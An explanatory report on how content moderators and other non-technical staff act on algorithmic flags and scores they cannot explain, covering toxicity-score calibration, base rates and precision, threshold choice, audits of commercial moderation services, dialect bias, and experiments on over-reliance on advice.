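# How moderators and other non-technical staff act on algorithmic outputs they cannot explain

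## Who receives automated outputs and what makes them opaque

Many organisations use software to sort posts, people or case files and leave staff to act on the results. A content moderator at a social media company decides whether to keep up a post that a model has marked as hate speech. A police officer opens a report that began with a platform's scanning software. Caseworkers read risk scores, and recruiters work down ranked lists of applicants. An *operator* here is a person who must decide or act on an algorithm's output but did not build the system. The output is *opaque* when the operator cannot inspect or assess the grounds for it.

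Content moderators are a good main case because the large platforms publish a fair amount about how moderation works, and the same few steps recur millions of times a day.

### One comment in the queue

Suppose a Facebook moderator opens the next item in the queue, a comment in which one man calls another by an ethnic slur. The comment appears in the standard layout for comments. Software has highlighted the slur, a tooltip defines it and explains how it should affect the decision, and a search box leads to the Community Standards, the rules that Facebook's owner, Meta, sets for users. Meta's *Training review teams* lists all of these among the tools that reviewers use daily. The list is not presented as complete, but it includes no score or error rate for the model that selected the comment.

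The highlighting does not explain the flag either, because it marks slurs and the names of dangerous organisations for the region, and the model may have responded to something else in the comment.

The comment is also hard to judge without context, because it may be abuse or it may be banter between friends who have reclaimed the word. Meta's *How review teams work* discusses this problem with slurs and adds that reviewers get extra information about a post "when necessary". The moderator may never see what relationship the two men have or what they wrote the day before. The moderator can leave the comment up, take it down or escalate it to specialists in the company's policy and operations teams. The decision does not change the model immediately, but it will later serve as training data.

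### How a post reaches a person

Moderators never see most posts that break the rules. Meta's *How technology detects violations*, last updated in 2023, states that for most types of violation, the company's systems find over 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it, and that most removals happen automatically.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes detection and removal as separate steps. One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. The prediction is an estimate, and what happens next depends on the level of certainty that someone at the company chose to require, which engineers call a threshold. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) announced that the company would rely more on automatic removal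 where a violation was extremely likely, so that reviewers could focus on the most consequential cases and on appeals.

The system removes near-certain violations automatically, and posts that the model rated harmless reach a moderator only if a user complains. Moderators therefore see an unrepresentative sample of the platform, with many cases such as bullying, where the answer depends on who is talking to whom. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, describes the same division of work across platforms and cites research that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing. A moderator who finds that a third of the flags in the queue are wrong cannot tell from this how often the automatic removals are wrong, because those are different posts.

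The last stage is appeal, in which a user whose post has disappeared asks the platform to review the decision. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives users there this right. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts in two years.

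The human share of this route is shrinking quickly. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. At Meta, large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) now handle half of all requests for human review, and the company plans for them to handle 90% of tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (Heise, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also reports the figure of one half, citing the company. Meta (2026) says people will keep making the riskiest decisions, such as those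 on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

Meta reports that in its latest tests, the automated systems replacing human reviewers made 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers and found 10% more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems take down harmless posts and handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and that users struggle to get mistakes fixed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes both accounts. Both could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve even while results in a small language get worse. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that has happened without figures for each language.

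### The forms an output takes

The simplest output is a *score*, a number, often between 0 and 1, that rises as the model rates an item more similar to the examples of a violation in its training data. Many operators get only a category label ("hate speech", "graphic violence") or a *flag*, which marks the item as suspect. With only a label, an operator can't distinguish an item just over the threshold from one far above it.

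*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) distinguishes prediction, which estimates the nature of content that is new to the system, from matching, which checks whether a file is already on record. Matching uses hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters the shade of one pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, so it also finds files that are nearly the same.

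A match is probably the easiest output for a lay person to check if they are allowed to see both files, but it can still mislead. Meta gives the example of two nearly identical images, one with a false headline about public health and the other with two words changed so that the headline is true. Software that looks for close resemblance may well treat the images as the same, while a person who reads both headlines will notice the difference.

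The order of the review queue is also an algorithmic output, though it may not look like one. Meta ranks posts for review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A post may therefore be at the top because it is spreading fast, even if it has only a modest chance of breaking a rule. Moderators can't tell from the position alone which factor put the post there, and those who take a high position to mean that the post breaks a rule are misreading it.

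Language models can also produce written recommendations, which propose a decision in a few sentences and give reasons for it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, count such texts among algorithmic decision systems, along with scores and classifications. A written recommendation is far easier to read than a score of 0.83, but its grounds are no easier to assess, because the stated reasons may have little to do with the computation that produced the recommendation.

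### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why algorithms are opaque to people: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, people's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine-learning models. Writers on the subject still start from that division, which is useful here because each source of opacity prevents operators from answering a different question they might have.

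When a system is opaque because of secrecy, someone in the company knows what it looks for and how sure it must be before it acts, but withholds that information. The usual justifications are that users would game the system if they knew how it worked, and that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both worries are sometimes sound, but argue that they also make it easier for decision-makers to hide bias and bad design. They propose that regulators start with the disclosure of error rates and how errors are distributed across groups, since this would not help users game the system or competitors copy it. They consider disclosure to the people a system judges, the wider public and competitors, but not to the staff who operate it. The case for secrecy seems even weaker for moderators, who already work with the company's tools and training materials every day.

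Lack of technical knowledge keeps staff from working out what an output means and how often it is wrong. A company could give its moderators a model's complete test results, but these would be of little use to anyone who had never learned to read them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes the point that opacity can depend on the user as well as on the system. An engineer can learn something from a score that is opaque to a moderator.

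Complexity prevents engineers as well as moderators from explaining why a particular post got its score. A neural network may contain billions of adjustable numbers, and Shenkman and colleagues explain that its intermediate steps typically do not correspond to the judgements a human would make along the way. People with the right training could in principle follow the computation, but it is far too long to follow in practice.

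Cofone and Strandburg hold that people overstate technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a great deal about even an inscrutable system, including its training data and main design choices. There may be no intelligible explanation for why a model flagged a particular post, but someone can estimate how often such flags are wrong by checking a few hundred of them. The error rate is often more useful than the explanation would be. A moderator who knew that four in ten hate-speech flags in a given dialect were mistaken would have a reason to slow down, whether or not anyone could explain how the model works.

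A remedy for one source of opacity may therefore leave the others untouched. Publishing a model's code removes the secrecy, but people who cannot read code still won't understand it. Similarly, training moderators will not reveal a threshold that the vendor of a purchased tool keeps confidential. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this lesson from Burrell to institutional oversight of AI, where the lack of technical knowledge reappears as a gap between what specialists know and what the reviewing body can review.

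### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

Many non-technical operators are skilled in other ways. *Subject expertise* is knowledge of the content, rules, language or people that a decision concerns. *Technical expertise* is the ability to test a model, read its error rates and change its settings. A person can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

A moderator who grew up speaking a regional dialect of Arabic might receive a post in that dialect with a hate-speech score of 0.83. The moderator immediately recognizes the offending word as an affectionate insult between cousins, but the score is much harder to interpret. The model may have learned from thousands of posts in the dialect and picked up a pattern the moderator missed. Or it may have learned almost entirely from standard Arabic, where the word is vile, in which case the score is nearly worthless. Being fluent in the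 dialect does not help the moderator tell which is true.

An engineer could tell them apart by measuring the model's errors on a sample of posts in the dialect, but a moderator would first need to say which of those posts really were hateful. Stenzel and colleagues give the example of the emoji of a thumb and forefinger joined in a circle, which signals approval in the United States and is offensive in Brazil. An insult classifier's error rate is meaningless unless people who know such things have labelled the test data.

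Platforms try to assign posts to reviewers who understand the subject. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, for example, describes automated routing based on reviewers' language and knowledge of the topic. But the people who understand the software usually work elsewhere in the company or for an outside vendor, and the moderator may have no way to reach them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta removed by mistake. A moderator who saw a run of strange removals on appeal at the time could have judged each post correctly and still had no way to tell that a software fault had caused them.

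### What counts as a good decision

This report uses *decision quality* as the standard for whether an output helps or harms. It has three parts: how often decisions are right under the applicable rule, how errors are distributed across groups, and whether anyone can justify a decision and correct it if it is wrong. The standard takes the rule as given, so a moderator who correctly applies a foolish policy has still made a good decision in this sense.

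The rate at which operators agree with a system is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether they improve on its decisions. Suppose a model flags 100 posts, of which 80 break the rule. A moderator who removes all 100 agrees with the model every time and makes 80 right decisions, but contributes nothing. A second moderator removes 76 of the 80 bad posts and 5 of the 20 innocent ones. This moderator agrees with the model only 81% of the time but makes 91 right decisions. Rewarding agreement would favor the less accurate moderator and encourage over-reliance, the habit of following wrong advice that one would have rejected unaided.

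Meta's method of checking its models is also circular. According to the company's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the models learn from reviewers' decisions, and Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If reviewers share a misunderstanding of some dialect, the model can learn it from them, and the two will then agree on posts that both have misjudged.

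Even measures that look independent can depend on the same human labels. The measured share of nudity and sexual activity in what people saw on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta says the rise occurred because better training and workflows changed how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimate.

Published error rates also need careful reading. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because people produced hundreds of billions of items, that ceiling would allow well over a hundred million wrongful removals, and the figure does not show what share of removals were wrong. TikTok's figure is more informative because it concerns the decisions themselves. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, that automated systems handled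 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that the company put the precision of those automated decisions at 97.6%. If these figures are right, about two and a half million removals in those six months were mistaken. Neither company's figure shows which languages or groups the mistakes affected. Reversals on appeal are not a substitute for error rates, because many people whose posts are removed never appeal.

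By this standard, an output that the operator cannot explain is sometimes a great help. Meta describes a case in which someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and then changed the profile. Each event looks harmless to a person reviewing the account. The system identified the combination as a takeover and stopped it, whereas a reviewer who insisted on understanding the warning first might have let the takeover succeed. But with the two health headlines, a reviewer who deferred to the match would remove a true statement. In both cases the operator has a flag but no explanation for it. When do such outputs make decisions better, and when do they make them worse?

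## How a score becomes a flag and what it does not say

Whether a flag improves a decision depends partly on the score behind it. A flag means only that a comment's score passed a threshold. Most toxicity models were not trained to predict rule-breaking, so the natural reading of their flags, "this probably breaks our rules", is wrong.

### What a toxicity model learns to predict

For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd workers to judge whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten people judged each of the 115,737 comments in the finished set. The raters often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

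Anyone who trains a model on such data has to turn ten answers into one target. One way is to take the majority vote, so a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack counts as an attack. The model's score then estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack. The other way is to keep the share, so the same comment has a target of 0.7, and the score estimates the fraction of raters who would call it an attack. If raters always split six to four in favor of calling a comment an attack, a perfect model would score it near 1 with the first method and 0.6 with the second. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that training on shares worked better, even for predicting the majority.

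This work led to Perspective, a scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that many publishers adopted for their comment sections. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. In an example from the service's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, the comment "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic.

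If the score is read as the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, 0.8 means eight readers in ten would do so, not that the comment is "80% toxic". "You are an idiot" would score high because most people would call it rude, even though it is a mild insult. A veiled threat that only two readers in ten recognise would score 0.2 and could be far more dangerous.

A score of 0.8 also does not mean "80% likely to break our rules", because the raters never saw the rules. A forum that tolerates ordinary insults would leave the idiot comment up whatever its score. A polite post that gives someone's home address may score close to zero and still break a rule against publishing private details. Wulczyn and colleagues caution that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's community.

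It also matters who the ten people are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, describes a 2022 finding that the more strongly raters held racist beliefs, the more readily they called African-American English toxic and the less readily they objected to language that attacked Black people.

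### Calibration and how it fails

Even the "eight out of ten people" reading holds only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning its scores match observed frequencies. If a score is meant to be the probability that a comment is toxic, about 80% of comments scored 0.8 should be toxic. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against assuming this, partly because neural networks tend to give overconfident scores. To check, someone has to have people label a sample of comments from across the range of scores, then calculate the share in each band that is toxic. Plotting those shares against the scores gives a calibration curve. If only 30% of comments scored around 0.8 are toxic, a score of 0.8 on that site corresponds to a 30% probability of toxicity.

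Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). They conclude that its scores do not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how far raters agree, which contradicts the documentation. One problem is that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of hardly any real forum.

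For example, suppose that in the half-toxic dataset, four in five comments with a score of 0.8 are toxic. A toxic comment is then four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic, there are 99 harmless comments for every toxic one, so the odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

A site could measure its own curve, but that curve may not hold elsewhere. Wu and Resnick explain why by imagining two kinds of text that get the same score. Suppose friendly swearing and real insults both score 0.8. If a gaming forum has more swearing and a newspaper's comment section has more insults, the share of toxic comments at 0.8 will differ between them even though the model is the same. Perspective's training data came from sources such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, and researchers then applied the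 model to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

Reclaimed slurs show the problem within a single community. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compares Perspective's score for identity attacks with the share of annotators who considered a post hate speech, using 100 posts for each slur. The gap varied by slur. For most of the slurs, annotators were less inclined to call a post hate speech if they assumed its author belonged to the group the slur targets. Perspective scores only the text, so it cannot take the author into account.

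Differences between languages can be even larger. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Any threshold between those scores would flag only the English word.

Calibration also worsens over time because the way people use and understand words changes. *Hatevolution* (2025) gives the example of terms for Asian communities that became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. The model may also change without notice. When researchers rescored a standard collection of text snippets with a later version of Perspective, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A moderator using a fixed threshold might have mistaken a drop like that for better behaviour. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers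 no direct help with migration. Sites that move to another service cannot assume that their old threshold will mean the same thing there.

### The same flag in two queues

What moderators most need to know about their flags is the *precision*, the share that are right. It depends on three quantities. *Recall*, r, is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. The *base rate*, b, is the share of all items in the stream that break the rules. Rule-breaking items with a flag make up rb of the stream, and harmless items with a flag make up f(1 − b), so

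precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Most of a model's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. If a model with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 checks 10,000 ordinary posts, of which 1% break the rules, it flags 90 of the 100 bad posts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 15% of those 585 flags are right.

If the same model runs on 10,000 posts that users have reported, of which 20% break the rules, it flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bad posts and 400 of the 8,000 harmless ones, so about 82% of the flags are right. The flag looks the same in both queues. A moderator who moves from the reports to the general queue and trusts the flags as much as before will remove a lot of harmless posts.

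These base rates are realistic. In Wulczyn and colleagues' data, 0.9% of a random sample of comments were personal attacks, compared with 16.9% of comments users made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for such attacks. The classifier had a recall of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.0034, which gave a precision of 63% on ordinary comments. If both rates carried over to the comments around blocks, precision there would be 97%. The rates probably would not carry over exactly, because heated arguments contain more harmless comments that resemble attacks.

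The formula also helps in judging a vendor's promises. With a base rate of 1%, raising the first model's recall from 0.9 to 1 would lift precision only from 15% to 17%, while cutting its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would lift precision to 48%. Where violations are rare, most of the wrong flags occur because there are so many harmless posts that could be flagged.

Automatic removal makes a system's precision harder to interpret because it takes the easiest cases out of the moderators' queue. Suppose a system raises 1,000 flags and 800 are right. It automatically removes the 600 highest-scoring posts, and 588 of those removals are correct. Moderators get the other 400 posts, of which only 212, or 53%, break the rules. The vendor can truthfully advertise a precision of 80% while moderators find that nearly half the flags they review are wrong.

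### Choosing the threshold

Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where the numbers of false flags and missed attacks are about equal. In 100,000 ordinary comments with 900 attacks, it would find 567 attacks, miss 333 and wrongly flag about 337 harmless comments. This suits researchers who want to count attacks, because the errors cancel out. A moderation team has no particular reason to want the two kinds of error to be equal. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 333 missed attacks but wrongly flag more harmless comments, and raising it would do the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error as long as some harmless comments score higher than some attacks.

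If the score were a calibrated probability p that a post breaks the rules, the right threshold for removal would depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let F be the harm of removing a harmless post and M the harm of leaving up a bad one. Removal has the lower expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If leaving up a real threat is nine times as bad as deleting a joke, it should be 0.1. F and M can't be measured by testing the model, because they are judgements about how much each mistake matters. Anyone who accepts a default threshold is accepting someone else's judgement.

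The person who sets the threshold may have no technical training, particularly in a small organisation. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, someone tuning the toxicity filter asked whether a higher threshold was more stringent. Another user explained that it was less stringent, because a higher threshold is harder to cross and so produces fewer flags. The confusion is understandable because "high" sounds strict, but someone who raised the threshold to tighten the filter would have loosened it.

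### How often commercial services are wrong

Organisations that cannot build a classifier can buy access to one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services from the outside, using about five million queries in 2024. The audit used four collections of English text that other researchers had labelled as hateful or harmless. The services differed widely, as the results for two of the collections show. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and hints.

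| Service | Civil Comments: harmless items flagged | Civil Comments: hateful items missed | SBIC: harmless items flagged | SBIC: hateful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Google's service caught almost all the harmful comments in Civil Comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, which its developer Jigsaw published, but much worse on SBIC. A buyer who looked only at results on the vendor's own data would have greatly overestimated how well Perspective works.

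The audit aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless items, so precision in real use would be much lower than in the test. On Civil Comments, 92% of Amazon's flags would be right with an even split. If 1% of comments were hateful, the same error rates would mean that only 11% of its flags were right. For Google the figure would be under 2%, hardly better than picking comments at random. Comments in real queues may also be harder to classify, because the overall test on Civil Comments included only items on which all the annotators had agreed.

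Some of the errors seem to come from the threshold rather than the model's ability to rank posts. On ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written implicit hate, Perspective gave a hateful item a higher score than a harmless one in about 83% of random pairs. Yet it missed 75% of the hateful items and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful items but also flagged more harmless ones.

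Hartmann and colleagues also investigated why the services made mistakes. They swapped words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones without changing the rest of each sentence. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, enough to push a harmless sentence over many thresholds. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful sentences less likely to be flagged.

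The labels used as the correct answers were not fully reliable either. Two members of the team read a sample of the false positives and judged that 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's were in fact hateful. This makes small differences between services hard to interpret, though it could not explain a false-positive rate of 58%. The services may also have changed since 2024. Most gave customers little help in choosing a threshold, and Google's disclaimer read, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

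### A test on African-American English

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The model is freely available and was trained on comments released by Jigsaw. Its average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African-American English tweets and 0.148 for the Standard American English ones. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

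Ghimire then varied the threshold, treating every tweet as harmless so that any flag counted as false. At every setting except the extremes, the model flagged a larger share of the tweets in African-American English. Changing a shared threshold can therefore shrink or widen the gap, but the gap closes only when the model flags everything or nothing.

The test has weaknesses. Some of the tweets surely were abusive, and another model had assigned the dialect labels. Ghimire also did not match the two sets by topic, so part of the gap may reflect topic rather than dialect. But *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) also reports that heavy use of African-American English raised toxicity scores, even when speakers were discussing nearly the same subject. It covers Perspective as well as open models, and its data include spoken interviews. The bias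 seems real, though Ghimire's figures are probably a poor guide to its exact size.

A flag deserves less trust on some posts than on others. Suppose the false-positive rate is 5% for one dialect and 10% for another, with a recall of 0.9 and a base rate of 1% in both. About 15% of flags would be right in the first dialect and 8% in the second. The moderator cannot see this difference from the flag. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers on unfamiliar data, therefore calls for tests on dialects and calibrated thresholds in any deployment.

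Ghimire also built a web page where lay people can move the threshold. It includes the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady", which scores 0.68. The same sentence with "Muslim" instead of "Christian" scores 0.90. A threshold of 0.7, which looks neutral, flags only the sentence about the Muslim man.

### Three judges of the same comments

Better models would not settle where the threshold belongs, because people also disagree about that. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of an AI system, professional moderators and ordinary users on ten real comments from AOL's news pages, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The AI system belonged to OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment software. It had already either published each comment, subject to a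 later human check, or held it for approval, and a paid moderator had then made the final decision. In a survey, 863 registered users read the same comments and chose whether to leave each one up, which gave 8,588 decisions.

The system had published seven of the ten comments, and the professionals had published five. Users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions. The system and the professionals disagreed on four comments, including both about hate speech. In three of the four, the system had published a comment that a professional then blocked, and most users agreed with the system each time.

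Users agreed with the system in 65% of decisions and with the professionals in 54%. Because users and the system both published most comments, they would agree about 56% of the time by chance alone. Chance agreement between users and professionals would be about 50%. Barnoy does not treat the users, the system or the professionals as the correct standard. Professionals have to apply a policy consistently and consider legal risk, which may explain why they were stricter.

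Ten comments are too few to show how the three would differ on hate speech or doxxing in general. The users were volunteers who saw only the text of each comment, without the thread or article, and OpenWeb ran the survey itself. The system's decision was also only a first step in a process that always included a human check.

In 35% of the study's decisions to publish, users agreed that the comment was uncivil but did not think it should be removed, often choosing the answer "toxic but not enough to justify removal". These made up 23% of all decisions, and another 34% were decisions to remove the comment. If everyone who chose removal also considered the comment toxic, users saw toxicity in about 57% of cases and wanted removal in 34%. A model that perfectly predicted the share of people who would call these comments toxic would therefore give them scores that were, on average, far higher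 than the share who wanted them removed.

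## How advice changes the operator's decision

Whether a tool improves decisions depends on how people respond to its output as well as on its accuracy. A moderator can prevent harm by overruling a wrong flag, or lose the benefit of a correct one by ignoring it. *Under-reliance*, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting correct advice that would have improved the decision. *Selective adherence* means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, and it can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

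### When advice helps

Suppose a moderator and a model each classify the same 1,000 posts as either breaking the rules or not. Working alone, the moderator would classify 850 correctly and the model 800. If their errors are independent, the model is right about 120 (80%) of the 150 posts the moderator would get wrong, and wrong about 170 (20%) of the 850 the moderator would get right. They agree on the other 710 posts, so the model's advice changes nothing there.

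Only the 290 disagreements matter. Let s₁ be the rate at which the moderator switches to the model's answer when the model is right, and s₂ the rate when the model is wrong. Then

change in accuracy = P(AI right, person wrong) × s₁ − P(AI wrong, person right) × s₂

| s₁ | s₂ | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 850 |
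| 50% | 50% | 60 | 85 | 825 |
| 70% | 30% | 84 | 51 | 883 |
| 100% | 100% | 120 | 170 | 800 |
| 100% | 0% | 120 | 0 | 970 |

A moderator who switches to the model's answer in half of all disagreements loses 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, because the moderator is right more often than the model when they disagree. One who switches 70% of the time when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong gains 3.3 points. The two moderators switch about equally often, in 145 and 135 of the 290 disagreements, but the second is better at choosing when to switch.

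If people can't tell good advice from bad, s₁ and s₂ are equal, and the change in accuracy is that shared rate multiplied by the difference in accuracy (the AI's minus the person's). Here the difference is −5 points, so giving way lowers accuracy on average. If the AI were right 90% of the time, giving way would raise it on average, but people who can't tell good advice from bad would then do best to follow the AI every time. A reviewer can improve on a more accurate tool only by picking out the cases in which it is wrong.

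The example favors the model by assuming that its errors are independent of the moderator's. In the worst case, the model would be wrong about all 150 posts that the moderator misjudges and 50 others. It could then correct none of the moderator's mistakes, and its advice could only do harm. Some overlap is likely at a company like Meta, whose models learn from reviewers' decisions. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a threat may be much worse than deleting a joke.

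When moderators can't see why a model flagged a post, it is harder for them to judge when to change their decision to match its advice. If a moderator could see that a friendly insult had triggered the flag, they could easily overrule it. When they see only the flag, they have to rely on their own confidence, their impression of the tool's record, and any information they have that the model lacked.

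### How well people judge a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use risk scores for criminal defendants. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each one short profiles of 25 real defendants whom US courts had released before trial. Participants estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Green and Chen randomly assigned 304 participants to also see a model's estimate; the other 250 did not.

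Each estimate earned a reward of 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant had broken the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% always earned 0.75, and a confident correct one earned close to 1. The average reward was 0.756 for people without the score, 0.786 for people with it, and 0.807 for the model alone. The score helped people, but on average they would have done better by copying it. Only 23.7% of those who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases.

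None of these results is impressive. In the data the profiles came from, 29.8% of released defendants had broken the terms of their release. If the rate was similar among the 500 defendants in the experiment, someone who answered "30%" every time without reading the profiles would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

Each participant saw a different set of defendants, so the model's average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no significant relationship to these differences. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

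The model used each defendant's age, type of offence, and record of arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The profiles participants saw contained the same five facts plus race and gender, so a participant who disagreed with the score usually had no new information to justify doing so.

*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that experiments like these, in which online workers read a few sentences about a case, may reveal little about how judges decide. This is a good reason not to apply their exact figures to courts. Judges also have more material than a short profile, which could help them make better overrides but could also give them more excuses for bad ones.

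### Why people follow wrong advice

One cause of over-reliance is *anchoring*, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy to Green and Chen, 79 said they used the score as a baseline. On average, seeing the score moved estimates 61% of the way from those made without it to the model's prediction.

The 58 participants who said they formed an opinion before consulting the score earned an average of 0.79, the same as those who started from the score. The ten who said they simply followed the score earned 0.81. Participants chose their own strategies, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if an employer required one of them.

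Operators also follow advice because it saves effort. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review research linking over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. They distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For a moderator, the first could be removing a harmless post because it was flagged, and the second could be overlooking a threat because it was not.

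People may also take advice as proof that someone has already done the checking. Li, Tu and colleagues studied this in *Power Echoes* (2026), using real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Fifty participants each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half worked alone, and half saw a suggestion labelled as coming from AI. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, using verdicts and reasons from earlier human moderators, so that the quality of a particular model would not affect the results.

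The researchers also altered many of the disputes by adding a cue to one side's statement, such as a reference to platform rules, a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language or irrelevant padding. Each of these five cues made participants working alone lean towards the merchant. Threats and offers of compensation did so whichever side made them. Participants said they saw a merchant's threat as official and a consumer's as emotional.

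The suggestions reduced most of these biases. In disputes with a threat, support for the consumer was 12.1 percentage points higher among participants who saw suggestions than among those who did not. In disputes with an offer of compensation, it was 6.4 points higher. Technical language no longer had a significant effect. Some participants said the suggestions directed them back to the points in dispute.

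When a statement cited platform rules, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher with AI suggestions than without. A new bias also appeared in favour of statements with web links, although none of the links worked. One participant found the links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", even if they would not open. Li and colleagues conclude that participants treated the suggestions as a "completed verification" and so had less reason to check for themselves.

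The effect also depended on how the suggestions presented their reasons. Reasons against one side significantly shifted support towards the consumer, while reasons for one side or a mixture of both did not. Two suggestions with the same verdict can therefore have different effects, so written advice may not be neutral.

The experiment shows that a single source of advice can reduce one bias and strengthen another. It does not show whether the suggestions made decisions more accurate, because it had no independent record of who was right in each dispute and the researchers had deliberately chosen good reasons. With 25 people in each group and many comparisons, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

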